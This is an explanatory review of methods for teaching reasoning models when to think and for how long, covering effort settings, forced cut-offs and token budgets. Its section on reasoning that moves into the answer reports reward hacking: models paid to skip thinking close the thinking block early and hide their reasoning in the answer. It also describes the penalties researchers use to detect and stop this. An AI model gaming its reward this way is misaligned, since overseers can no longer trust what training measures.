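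In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) use two control tokens to represent the choice between a short response and a long one. They first fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on matched pairs of long and short solutions so that it can write both kinds. They then use reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct short response, slightly less for a correct long one and −1 for a wrong answer.

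Ordinary GRPO failed here because the choice depends on a single control token. GRPO averages the learning signal over every token in a response, so the control token gets about 1/400 of the signal in a 400-token response but only about 1/8,000 in an 8,000-token response. The model therefore learned much faster from its short responses than from its long ones. Within 120 training steps, it had almost stopped producing long responses, even for hard problems.

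Thinkless solves this by giving the control token a fixed weight, whatever the length of the response. The weight also has to be small. A large weight made the model quickly assign problems to long thinking because its short responses were still poor, before training could improve them. When the weight was small, long responses became more common at first, then gave way to short ones as the short ones became more accurate.

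After training, Thinkless used its thinking mode on 13% of grade-school problems, 52% of MATH-500 problems and all of the AIME problems. It used less than half as many tokens as the original model on MATH-500, but its accuracy there fell from 86.1% to 81.8%. On AIME, the hardest of the three sets, a system with a separate router sent only 47% of problems to the thinking model and scored 16.7%, compared with 27.3% for Thinkless.

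### Learning how long to think

Choosing whether to think settles only the first step. Once thinking has begun, the model still needs a reason to stop at a sensible point. Shim and colleagues address this in When2Think with a bonus for brevity that depends on how hard the problem is. They run the original model several times on each problem and record how often it succeeds and how many tokens it uses on average. In training, a wrong answer earns no bonus. A correct answer without thinking earns the full bonus, and a correct answer with thinking earns this share of it:

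share of bonus = exp(−0.9 × success rate × length ÷ average length)

Long thinking reduces the bonus for a correct attempt much more on easy problems than on hard ones. If the original model solves a problem 90% of the time, a correct attempt keeps 67% of the bonus at half the usual length and 20% at twice the usual length. If the model solves it only 10% of the time, those shares are 96% and 84%.

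On MATH-500, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model used thinking on roughly 20% of the easiest problems and more than 70% of the hardest. Training didn't always save tokens. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school math problems, the model's average token use rose from 590 to 1,052 and its accuracy rose by 6.3 points. A 7-billion-parameter version also used more tokens on AIME problems than before training.

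Training the model to choose whether to think mostly saved tokens on easier questions. Skipping thinking wasn't the main source of the accuracy gain, since a version trained to always think scored slightly higher on GSM-Plus and about the same on the AIME.

Xu and colleagues focus on keeping training from putting correct long attempts at a disadvantage. They start with Qwen2.5 base models, which haven't yet learned to think at length, and fine-tune them on both long and short solutions. Fine-tuning alone taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce both kinds of solution, but not when to use each. It skipped thinking on 42% of MATH-500 problems and 54% of the much harder AIME problems. After reinforcement learning, it skipped thinking on 70% of MATH-500 problems and 4% of AIME problems.

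The reinforcement learning stage changes GRPO's scoring and weighting. It first scores responses on correctness alone, then adds a small bonus to correct short ones. A correct long response misses the bonus, but its length can no longer pull its score below the average. The stage also adjusts how much each response contributes to learning, so that long responses don't lose most of their influence, and gives extra weight to the token that selects the mode.

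The 1.5-billion-parameter version used 41% fewer tokens than a model that always thought, and was 3.7 points more accurate. For comparison, the researchers trained AdaptThink and Thinkless from the same fine-tuned model. AdaptThink used 38% fewer tokens but was only 0.9 points more accurate, while Thinkless used 33% fewer and was 1.5 points less accurate.

The four methods look more alike on hard problems. This table gives their results on the 2024 AIME with 1.5-billion-parameter models.

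| Method | Accuracy without and with the method | Average tokens without and with the method | Problems answered without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink | 29.4%, 31.0% | 12,073, 6,679 | 40.4% |
| Thinkless | 28.0%, 27.3% | 18,063, 7,099 | 0% |
| When2Think | 46.0%, 56.0% (best of three attempts) | 14,195, 10,236 | 0% |
| Stable adaptive thinking | 25.7%, 28.1% | 35,829, 23,258 | 3.7% |

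The rows aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different starting models, length limits and ways of counting a success. The exam also has only 30 problems. Still, three of the four models thought about almost every problem and used far fewer tokens than before, so most of their savings must have come from shorter thinking.

It is also unclear how much these special rewards add to ordinary training. In Shim and colleagues' own tests, DeepScaleR scored 58.0% on the same exam using 8,473 tokens, which was slightly more accurate than When2Think with slightly fewer tokens. DeepScaleR was trained on the same problems, with a length cap but no bonus for brevity. When2Think did better on GSM-Plus, matching DeepScaleR's accuracy with about a fifth fewer tokens.

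### Reasoning that moves into the answer

A model that is rewarded for skipping thinking can earn the reward while still reasoning. The training software usually checks only whether the thinking block is empty, so the model can close the block at once and write its reasoning in the answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to encourage.

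Gan and colleagues found an extreme case in a model from the first stage of AutoThink training. Its "non-thinking" responses to the 2024 AIME averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its thinking responses. One response that the reward counted as non-thinking began with the end-of-thinking marker, then continued reasoning with the usual "Wait" and "Alternatively". It produced a second end-of-thinking marker before reaching the right answer.

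A model can move its reasoning into the answer even when training gives no bonus for skipping the thinking block. Lai and Nissim trained one model only on responses with thinking turned off and rewarded only correctness. Its answers averaged 2,325 tokens on MATH-500 and 8,380 on the AIME, compared with 1,472 and 5,882 for a model trained in both modes for the same number of steps. If writing out the working helps the model get the answer right and the thinking block is closed, rewarding correctness alone encourages it to put the working in the answer.

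Thinkless largely avoids the problem because its fine-tuning trains the model thoroughly to answer briefly in short mode. Gan and colleagues report that this fine-tuning uses about two million examples, roughly 50 times as many as the reinforcement learning stage. They report that AdaptThink uses a defence that takes less compute, a single length limit for all responses without thinking. One limit can't suit every question, because a full chain of reasoning about an easy sum may be shorter than a plain solution to an olympiad problem.

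Their own method sets a separate limit for each question on the length of a response without thinking. When the model does think, the text after the marker is normally a clean solution with the exploring already done, so its length is a reasonable estimate of how many tokens a direct answer needs. The limit is twice the average length of these solutions across the model's thinking attempts at the question. If the solutions average 450 tokens, a response without thinking may use up to 900. If none of the attempts included thinking, the limit is 1,000 tokens.

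A response without thinking earns 2 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, provided it stays within the length limit. If it exceeds the limit, it earns −2 even if it is correct. A response with thinking earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model therefore gets the lowest reward for hiding long reasoning in the answer, and is never penalized for thinking openly.

This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's average accuracy on the five sets of maths problems from 37.0% to 41.0% and cut its average response from 12,736 tokens to 5,893. Responses without thinking averaged 837 tokens, compared with 2,281 for AdaptThink at its usual setting.

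Gan and colleagues also removed the limit to see whether it was responsible. They measured the share of responses without thinking that contained words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Without the limit, this share rose from 3.9% after 100 training steps to 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500. With the limit, it was 5.1% after 500 steps. A word count can miss reasoning that uses other words, but the short responses support the same conclusion.

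Zhang and colleagues had run a similar word check on AdaptThink and found hidden reasoning in only 7.9% of the smaller model's responses without thinking and 4.2% of the larger model's. Their test included many easier problems, whereas Gan and colleagues left out the grade-school and MATH-500 sets as too simple. The incentive to hide reasoning is strongest on problems that need it, so an easy test can understate how common it is.

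All of these methods trained models on mathematics, where software can check the answers, and the token savings don't always carry over to other subjects. Gan and colleagues also tested them on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their model used about half as many tokens as the original and got about two fewer of the 198 questions right. Thinkless used about a third as many tokens as the original, but its accuracy fell from 36.9% to 28.8%. AdaptThink at its usual setting was about as accurate as the original and saved no tokens.

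## Do models think longest where it helps most?

Difficulty is only a rough guide to where thinking helps. If a model spent most of its tokens on the hardest questions, and those questions were beyond its ability, the extra thinking wouldn't improve its answers.

A test of how well a model allocates its thinking has to measure both where the model uses extra tokens and how much they improve its answers. A model overthinks if it continues when more tokens no longer help, and underthinks if it stops when more would have improved the answer.

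### How length varies from task to task

In September 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for programming. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) compares the two models on requests from OpenAI employees, sorted by the number of tokens the model generated. In the 10% of requests with the fewest tokens, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. In the 10% with the most, it spent twice as long as GPT-5 reasoning, editing and testing code.

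Two months later, OpenAI reported a similar change in ChatGPT. According to *GPT‑5.1* (2025), GPT-5.1 Thinking was roughly twice as fast as GPT-5 Thinking on the fastest tasks and took twice as long on the slowest. OpenAI also released a chart of token use, and the news site Aigazine lists the chart's values.

| Percentile | Tokens used by GPT-5.1 compared with GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 10th | 57% fewer |
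| 30th | 31% fewer |
| 50th | The same |
| 70th | 21% more |
| 90th | 71% more |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the ratio of tokens in long responses (90th percentile) to tokens in short ones (10th percentile) therefore grew about fourfold.

Aigazine treats the percentiles as levels of difficulty, but OpenAI describes the tasks only as fastest and slowest, and it sorted the GPT-5-Codex requests by token count. Sorting by length can't show whether the long responses went to the hard tasks. For example, a model could spend 100 tokens on a randomly chosen half of its requests and 3,000 on the rest. Compared with a model that spends 1,000 on every request, it would use 90% fewer tokens on its shortest requests and three times as many on its longest. This is the same kind of pattern as GPT-5-Codex's, but the model wouldn't need to recognise hard tasks to produce it.

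OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) gives an example of a plainly easy request. When asked for a command that lists installed software packages, GPT-5 used about 250 tokens at medium effort and GPT-5.1 used about 50. GPT-5's visible reply was a single short command, so nearly all of its 250 tokens must have been reasoning.

Benchmark scores are a rough check on whether GPT-5.1 cut tokens on tasks that needed them. OpenAI lists nine tests of both models at high effort. GPT-5.1 scored higher on five, lower on three and the same on one. Its score rose from 72.8% to 76.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but fell from 81.1% to 77.9% on a simulated retail customer-service test. The models also differ in other ways, and benchmarks contain few requests as easy as the one about packages, so the scores are weak evidence about the requests that use the fewest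 tokens.

Researchers can study open-weight models more closely. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared the shortest and longest responses that one such model, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill, gave on MATH-500. The 100 shortest averaged 262 tokens and tended to begin with "To" or "First", while the 100 longest averaged about 24,400 tokens and tended to begin with "Okay" or "Alright".

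Lin and colleagues then made the model start its thinking with "To" and changed nothing else. Across four sets of questions in maths, science and programming, its responses became 5.4 times shorter on average, and it kept 60% of its original accuracy. A 32-billion-parameter version wrote responses 3.3 times shorter and kept 68%. The word "To" carries no information about how hard a question is, so the length of a model's response depends partly on how it begins. The large loss of accuracy also shows that much of the longer thinking had been useful.

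In 2026, OpenAI put more emphasis on using fewer tokens overall. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) says the company trains the model to complete tasks both successfully and efficiently, so that it takes a more direct path through a task. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claimed better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. On GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test of professional projects, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor and generated 22% fewer output tokens, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

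A lower total doesn't show which tasks used fewer tokens. Output tokens also include the answer and any tool calls, so the 22% doesn't measure thinking alone.

### What more effort achieves

Effort settings allow a more direct test because the same model can attempt the same questions with more or less thinking. High effort helped OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models far more on competition maths than on general knowledge, and the smaller model did worse with it on airline customer service.

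OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) allows a similar comparison for a newer commercial model. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows in 55 fields, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6, 13.1 points above Claude Fable 5. At medium effort it led by 11.4 points, so its best result was only 1.7 points above its medium-effort result. The announcement's results table lists Sol's score as 52.7%, which would make the gain even smaller.

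More time made a larger difference on ExploitGym, in which a model tries to turn real software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, succeeded on 24.9% of tasks with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with a six-hour limit. The model can also use the extra time to run code and learn from the results, so the improvement isn't due to longer thinking alone.

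Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of its gain in capability by high effort, and that gains above that level are uneven and depend on the task. At max, the model runs slower and costs more than at xhigh, "often for only a small gain". Anthropic recommends max only for measuring the limit of what the model can do and for rare tasks in which time and tokens don't matter. It gives no figures, but it charges customers for these tokens, so it has little commercial reason to play down their value.

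These diminishing returns affect comparisons between companies. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. OpenAI ran Astra at xhigh and Fable at max, so part of the cost gap may come from the settings. Fable might have scored almost as well at a lower setting for less money. The two scores also covered different numbers of tasks, 122 for Astra and 113 for Fable.

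### Answers that settle before thinking stops

One possible reason for diminishing returns is that the model already has its answer but keeps thinking. Researchers can check for this by interrupting the model at regular intervals and making it answer.

Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested three open-weight models on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. For each problem, they saved up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning from each of 64 random seeds. They then cut the saved reasoning at every 1,000 tokens, added a short phrase that introduces a final answer, and recorded what the model wrote next.

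They also measured how certain the model was of each answer, as the lowest probability it gave any token in that answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60, its certainty is 0.60. An average would be misleading because one doubtful digit is enough to make a numerical answer wrong.

For the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, correct answers accumulated steadily until about 10,000 tokens and then levelled off, with only marginal gains beyond 25,000. The 70-billion-parameter version levelled off at about 20,000 tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the most accurate of the three, produced most of its correct answers within 10,000.

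Average certainty kept rising towards 1 after the number of correct answers had levelled off. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that the later thinking mainly reinforced the answer the model already had. This happened with wrong answers as well as right ones, so high certainty late in the process is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Some problems stayed uncertain until the 32,000-token limit, so the plateau in the average doesn't mean that every problem had settled.

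Other researchers look for the answer without interrupting the model, by examining its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes each token. They collect activations at many points in finished responses and label each point with the answer the model eventually gave. They then train a probe, a small classifier, to predict that answer from the activations alone. If the probe can do this halfway through new responses, the activations there already contained information about the answer.

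*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana et al., 2026) used probes of this kind on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU's mostly factual questions, the probes could identify the final answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, the models' answers formed more gradually. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) trained probes to predict whether an answer reached partway through the reasoning was correct. The probes were accurate, so the models' activations contained a useful signal for stopping that the models often didn't use.

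A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model can use it. Later thinking that leaves the answer unchanged isn't always wasted, because a model that never checked its answers would miss its mistakes. To measure the waste, researchers have to stop the model early and count how many correct answers it loses.

Lin and colleagues used activations to move thinking from one part of a response to another. Language models process each token through a series of layers. If the predicted next token changes a lot between the early layers and the last one, the researchers treat that point in the reasoning as difficult. To change the model's pace, they add a fixed vector to its activations:

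new activations = old activations + α × v

They obtain v by comparing the activations from short and long responses to the same maths problems. A positive α makes the reasoning more concise, and a negative α makes it more careful. Their software raises α on easy passages and lowers it on difficult ones.

Without any retraining, this improved accuracy by 1.3% on average and used 8.6% fewer tokens. These gains are modest, but they show that the models normally put some tokens in the wrong places.

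### When longer thinking makes answers worse

In many datasets, long responses are wrong more often than short ones. That alone doesn't show that longer thinking causes mistakes, because hard questions lead to both longer responses and more mistakes. A fair comparison has to keep the question the same and vary only the length.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) compared accuracy at different reasoning lengths in two ways. First, they asked models for different amounts of reasoning. Second, they gave no instruction about length, sampled several responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest and compared accuracy across the ranks. Each question appears once in every rank, so the longest responses don't include a larger share of hard questions.

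Researchers designed tasks to reveal inverse scaling, in which performance falls as thinking gets longer. One task asks how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but adds an irrelevant probability about the variety of the fruit. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more likely they were to use the probability in their answer. OpenAI's o-series models resisted this kind of distraction better, but were more likely to apply a familiar method when a question resembled a well-known puzzle.

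In another task, models predict a student's grade from facts about the student's life. Study time is a good predictor, and models often started with it. With longer reasoning, some gave more weight to plausible but less useful details such as sleep. Showing the models a few solved examples largely corrected this.

These experiments show that longer thinking can cause errors, but they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Gema and colleagues chose tasks likely to produce the effect. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. For a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic warns that max effort can lead to overthinking on some tasks that need structured output or depend less on intelligence. Anthropic doesn't say how large the effect is, but developers can test for it by running the same tasks at high and max effort.

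### Adding "Wait" to prolong thinking

Researchers can also force a model to continue after it tries to stop, using a simple method introduced in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025). When the model is about to generate the end-of-thinking marker, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait" to the reasoning. The model then continues, often by checking what it has just written.

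"s1: Simple test-time scaling" describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on only 1,000 worked solutions. When the model tried to stop thinking, the researchers blocked its end-of-thinking marker and added the word "Wait" to make it continue. This raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, from 50% to 57%, or about two more problems out of 30. The gains flattened as they repeated the method, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into a loop.

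Lin and colleagues tried adding "Wait" up to three times with four other open-weight models (two R1-Distill models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-8B), sampling eight responses to each question. This worked less well than their own way of slowing the models down, and repeating it sometimes reduced accuracy. Their own method raised average accuracy by 0.51 points at the mildest setting and 1.46 at the next, but only 1.17 at the strongest.

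A simple calculation shows how the same word can help one model and harm another. Let p be the model's accuracy before the extension, r the share of wrong answers it then corrects, and b the share of right answers it spoils:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × b

Suppose r is 25% and b is 10%. A model that starts at 50% accuracy corrects 12.5% of all its answers and spoils 5%, for a gain of 7.5 points. A model that starts at 80% corrects 5% and spoils 8%, so it loses 3 points. With these values, the extension stops helping once the model's starting accuracy reaches about 71%.

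The values are invented, but the formula suggests why early gains might not carry over to stronger models, which have fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. Many stronger models have also learned to check their work before stopping, which would leave fewer errors for a forced check to find. The word "Wait" may also suggest to the model that there is an error when there is none.

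### Stopping too soon

Underthinking is harder to spot than overthinking, because a short response doesn't show what the model would have found by continuing. Anthropic describes an example in Claude Haiku 5.5, which is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early when it runs at low effort with long agent prompts.

Anthropic ran into both kinds of error with Claude Code, its programming tool, in early 2026. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Claude Opus 4.6 launched in the tool in February with high effort as the default. Some users complained that the model used too many tokens and occasionally thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

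Anthropic's internal tests had supported the change. For most tasks, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less delay, and avoided the occasional very long waits. But users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. The company reversed the change on 7 April and later set Opus 4.7's default to xhigh.

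This case is useful because Anthropic changed a setting and left the models themselves alone. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the underlying model weights weren't affected. But two other faults in the same period make the complaints harder to interpret:

- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd choices of tools.
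- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. In one later test, the instruction lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%.

Before 26 March, the lower default was the only one of the three changes in place, so neither fault can explain complaints from that period. Claude Code displayed a message about the new default, so some of those complaints may have come from users who knew that effort had gone down and were looking for signs of it. Anthropic says the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that its own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first.

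The complaints are still compatible with Anthropic's test results. If medium effort does almost as well on most tasks and much worse on a few, the average barely changes. Suppose accuracy stays at 95% on nine tasks out of ten and falls from 60% to 40% on the tenth. The overall score drops by only 2 points, from 91.5% to 89.5%, but someone who uses the tool mainly for the hardest tasks loses a third of their successes. Anthropic hasn't published results by task difficulty that would show whether this happened.

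Newer models may still make both mistakes. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers saw unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon, despite the models' impressive benchmark results. These are individual experiences, with no count of how often either problem occurred. OpenAI believes some reviewers missed last-minute improvements to the models, but acknowledges that it still has work to do on the user experience.

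## What happens when a response or a task reaches its limit?

When a model reaches a limit before it has finished, its output may be cut off or it may be forced to move from reasoning to its answer, depending on the software around it. With an advisory budget, the model is given the amount it has left and should finish in time, but the budget itself doesn't stop a model that runs over.

### Hard cuts

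The software that runs a model counts tokens as the model generates them. When the count reaches the output cap, the software stops generation and returns the text so far, even if it ends mid-word. The cap is normally a software setting that isn't in the prompt, so the model doesn't shorten its response to fit.

Reaching the end of the context window has the same effect. Anthropic also counts images and tool definitions towards the window, so a long request can leave less room for output than the cap allows. If the window holds 200,000 tokens and the prompt takes up 190,000, the model has 10,000 left for its response, even if the developer set a cap of 64,000.

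Developers learn about a hard cut from a code that comes with the response. This table lists the codes in OpenAI's guide to reasoning models and in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*.

| Why the response ended | OpenAI's code | Anthropic's code |
|---|---|---|
| The model finished | `completed` | `end_turn` |
| It reached the output cap | `incomplete`, with the reason `max_output_tokens` | `max_tokens` |
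| It filled the context window | `incomplete`, with the reason `max_output_tokens` | `model_context_window_exceeded` |

OpenAI gives the same reason for stopping whether a response reaches the output token cap or fills the context window. To decide whether to raise the cap or shorten the prompt, a developer has to compare the token counts in the response with both limits.

Anthropic has changed how it handles requests that might not fit in the context window. Before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system silently lowered the output cap until the request fitted. For Claude 3.7 and the early Claude 4 models, it returned an error instead. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, according to Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*, a developer can request the maximum output without knowing the exact length of the input. If the response fills the window first, the developer receives the partial response and a separate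 code for that case.

### Paying for a response with no answer

When a hard cut falls inside the thinking block, an OpenAI customer pays for reasoning they can't see and gets no answer.

*Responses API* (2026), a February post on OpenAI's developer forum, documents blank responses from gpt-5.2-codex, an OpenAI programming model. The developer who wrote it sent the same security question five times at each of several settings and counted how many replies were blank.

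| Reasoning effort | Blank responses with a cap of 350 tokens | Blank responses with a cap of 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| low | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| medium | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| high | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Five attempts are too few to give reliable rates, but more effort should produce more overflows when the cap stays the same. A second prompt asked the model to run the unit tests in a repository and report which ones failed. At high effort, all five responses were blank even with a cap of 800 tokens. The developer hadn't given the model any tools, so it needed only one sentence to explain that it couldn't run the tests.

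A blank response contains a reasoning item but no message. This can mislead a program that reads only the answer text, because the program gets an empty string. OpenAI's sample code checks whether a response is incomplete. If it is, the code prints any partial answer or, if there is none, reports that the model ran out of tokens during reasoning.

The forum post suggests retrying a limited number of times with a higher cap or lower effort. The customer pays for failed attempts too, so if the first attempt hits its 4,000-token cap and the second finishes after 6,000, the customer pays for 10,000 output tokens to get one answer.

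OpenAI's suggested starting reserve of 25,000 tokens is more than 60 times the 400-token cap in the forum post. Developers can adjust the reserve once they know how many tokens their prompts need. Setting a high cap costs nothing, because OpenAI charges for the tokens a model generates, not for the unused allowance.

### How a forced transition works

Raising the cap doesn't help if the model never closes its thinking block. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which compares the Mellum2 language model with several others, found that the thinking versions of two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, kept reasoning on some prompts until they filled the context window. Without a limit on generation, the tests were expensive and the models' scores were close to zero.

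The researchers solved this with vLLM, a program for running open-weight models that can end a model's thinking block after a chosen number of tokens. They set an arbitrary limit of 32,000 tokens for every thinking model because Qwen hadn't published an official threshold for models of this size. They suspect that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own attempts, since larger models in the same families stop much more reliably. That would fit the effect of length caps during reinforcement learning, since a model that only imitates finished solutions never encounters those caps.

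A forced transition has four steps:

1. The software sets a thinking budget and lets the model generate.
2. If the model closes its thinking block within the budget, the software does nothing and the model goes on to its answer.
3. If the count reaches the budget first, the software pauses the model and adds the end-of-thinking marker to the text, often with a short closing phrase.
4. The software runs the model again on the whole sequence, and the model continues from the inserted text.

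The model reads the inserted words as part of its own output because the software adds them to the same sequence as the text the model has written. If the thinking budget equaled the output cap, the forced transition would come too late to help.

The procedure doesn't require any special features in the model. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He et al., 2025) uses two ordinary calls to an R1-Distill model. The first call uses the budget as its output cap. If generation reaches the cap, the second call continues from the unfinished text, with the marker and a cue for the final answer added at the end. If the model has already closed its thinking block and is partway through writing a solution, the second call adds only the cue.

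Developers need to be able to insert text into an unfinished response. Ma and colleagues didn't have that access to closed models, so they couldn't test them. Older Claude models, for example, don't let developers supply the beginning of a response while thinking is on.

### The model doesn't see the cut coming

In a typical forced transition, the prompt doesn't mention the budget, so the model writes the same text before the cut as it would without a budget. The model might use its last few hundred tokens on a promising calculation or on an approach it has just begun.

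With the same random seed and other conditions unchanged, a model writes the same first 512 thinking tokens whether its budget is 512 or 4,096 tokens. One long run can therefore supply the answer for every shorter budget. *ThinkJev* (2026) uses this in its method for reading a model's decision at several points in its reasoning.

The software pauses the model's reasoning at 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. At each point, it copies the model's stored state, adds an early-stop sentence to the copy and reads the decision from the copy. The original then continues without the added sentence. The software also reads the decision at zero tokens, with an empty thinking block, and at the end of the full reasoning, which can be up to 4,096 tokens long. This takes far less computation than running the model separately for each budget.

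This shortcut works only if the prompt doesn't state the token budget. If it did, a model with a 512-token budget might reason differently from the start, and the first 512 tokens of a longer run would no longer show what it would do with that budget.

### What to write at the cut

Researchers use different text to end the thinking block. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds the end-of-thinking marker, sometimes followed by the words "Final Answer:". Ma and colleagues use the same words for maths and science. For programming, they add the symbols that open a block of code, so the model has to start writing the program immediately.

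*REChart* (2026), a study of models that edit charts by writing code, puts its closing phrase before the marker. The phrase begins "Time is up" and then says, in the first person, that the model needs to give its final answer based on what it has considered so far. Qwen3's closing sentence also gives limited time as the reason for answering.

Suppose the software cuts off the model's working on the earlier train journey problem after "From 14:50 to 16:50 is 2 hours. From 16:50 to". The table shows what the model is supposed to do next under each kind of ending.

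| Ending | What the model has to continue from | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Marker alone | The start of an ordinary answer | The model can work out the missing 25 minutes in its answer, but the answer may become long |
| Marker and "Final Answer:" | A label that calls for the result | The answer is short and easy for grading software to find, but there is little room to finish the calculation |
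| Sentence about time, then the marker | Thinking that ends with a reason for stopping | The switch to the answer is less abrupt, and the model can still explain its result |

The likely effects can be inferred from how models continue text, but a particular model may behave differently. A model trained on similar endings has an advantage because the inserted text is closer to its training data.

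A forced transition can also produce an answer when the model would otherwise give none. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their model sometimes got stuck in an endless loop. Forcing it to answer after about 30,000 thinking tokens raised its score from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500 and from 56.6% to 57.6% on GPQA Diamond, and left its AIME score unchanged. Each gain amounts to about two more correct answers. At lower budgets, a forced transition also interrupts reasoning that was still making progress, which can lower accuracy.

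### Claude's older thinking budget

It is less clear what happened when Claude reached a manual thinking budget. Anthropic described the budget as a target, but in its guidance for older Claude models on Amazon's cloud, the company also calls the budget the maximum number of tokens Claude may use for reasoning.

These descriptions don't make clear whether the system closed the thinking block near the budget, Anthropic trained Claude to finish at roughly the right length, or both. They also don't establish whether Anthropic inserted a closing phrase. Results from forced transitions in open-weight models may therefore not apply to these Claude models.

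When Claude could think between tool calls, the budget covered all the thinking blocks in a turn, so a developer could set it higher than the output cap for a single request.

### Stating a limit in the prompt

A developer can try to avoid interrupting the model by telling it how many tokens it may use, but this worked poorly with the open-weight models researchers tested in 2025.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 budgets between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. They told it to finish within 100 tokens of the budget, to take the number very seriously and to keep track of it. The model didn't keep to the budgets, and its accuracy didn't correlate with them. The researchers found only one example in which it mentioned its budget while thinking.

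Muennighoff and colleagues trained their model to follow limits in the prompt, but it still couldn't count tokens reliably. With a token limit in the prompt, it stayed within the allowed range in only two of five test runs. With a forced transition, all five runs stayed within the range, which is guaranteed because the software counts the tokens.

They also tried limiting the number of reasoning steps, each meant to be about 100 tokens. The model stayed within the range in three of five runs, but when it had fewer steps, it made each one longer, so its total token use barely changed.

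General instructions to think for a short or a long time worked better. They changed how much the model thought, although the researchers tested this in only two runs. A model can learn that some responses are longer than others without keeping an exact count.

### Anthropic's countdown

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a beta feature that gives Claude an advisory budget for a whole task, covering thinking, tool calls, tool results and visible text. The system inserts a countdown of the remaining budget into the conversation and updates it as Claude works, so Claude does not have to keep count itself.

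Anthropic gives an example in which a user asks Claude to check a code repository for security problems. The budget is 100,000 tokens, and Claude needs three requests to finish the task.

| Request | What counts against the budget | Tokens used | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking and a tool call | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | The tool's result (2,800), then more thinking and a second tool call (4,000) | 6,800 | 88,200 |
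| 3 | The second tool's result (1,200), then the final report (6,000) | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The developer's program resends the whole conversation with each request, but each piece of text counts toward the budget only once. Over the three requests, the program sends about 20,800 tokens and Claude generates 15,000. The total, about 35,800, is nearly twice the 19,000 that count toward the budget. In a longer task the gap would grow, because the program would resend the early messages many more times.

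In this example, Claude finishes with most of its budget unused. Anthropic says that as the budget runs down, Claude thinks less and tries to finish gracefully, for instance by summarising its findings or reporting its progress. It may go over the budget to finish an action it has already started if stopping halfway would cause more trouble. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happens or how far over Claude goes.

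Only the output cap can force Claude to stop generating, and it applies to each request separately. Anthropic's sample request sets a task budget of 64,000 tokens and an output cap of 128,000, so a single response could use twice the budget for the whole task before the cap stops it, and a task can involve many responses. Anthropic recommends using the budget as a target and the cap as protection against runaway generation.

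A few details of the countdown matter when a task runs long:

- A message that returns tool results continues the current budget. An ordinary user message, such as "Continue", starts a fresh one, although the countdown still includes earlier history that remains in the conversation.
- If the developer's program replaces old messages with a summary, it has to report how much of the budget remains. With a budget of 128,000 tokens and 45,000 already spent, it would send 83,000. Otherwise, the countdown returns to the full total.
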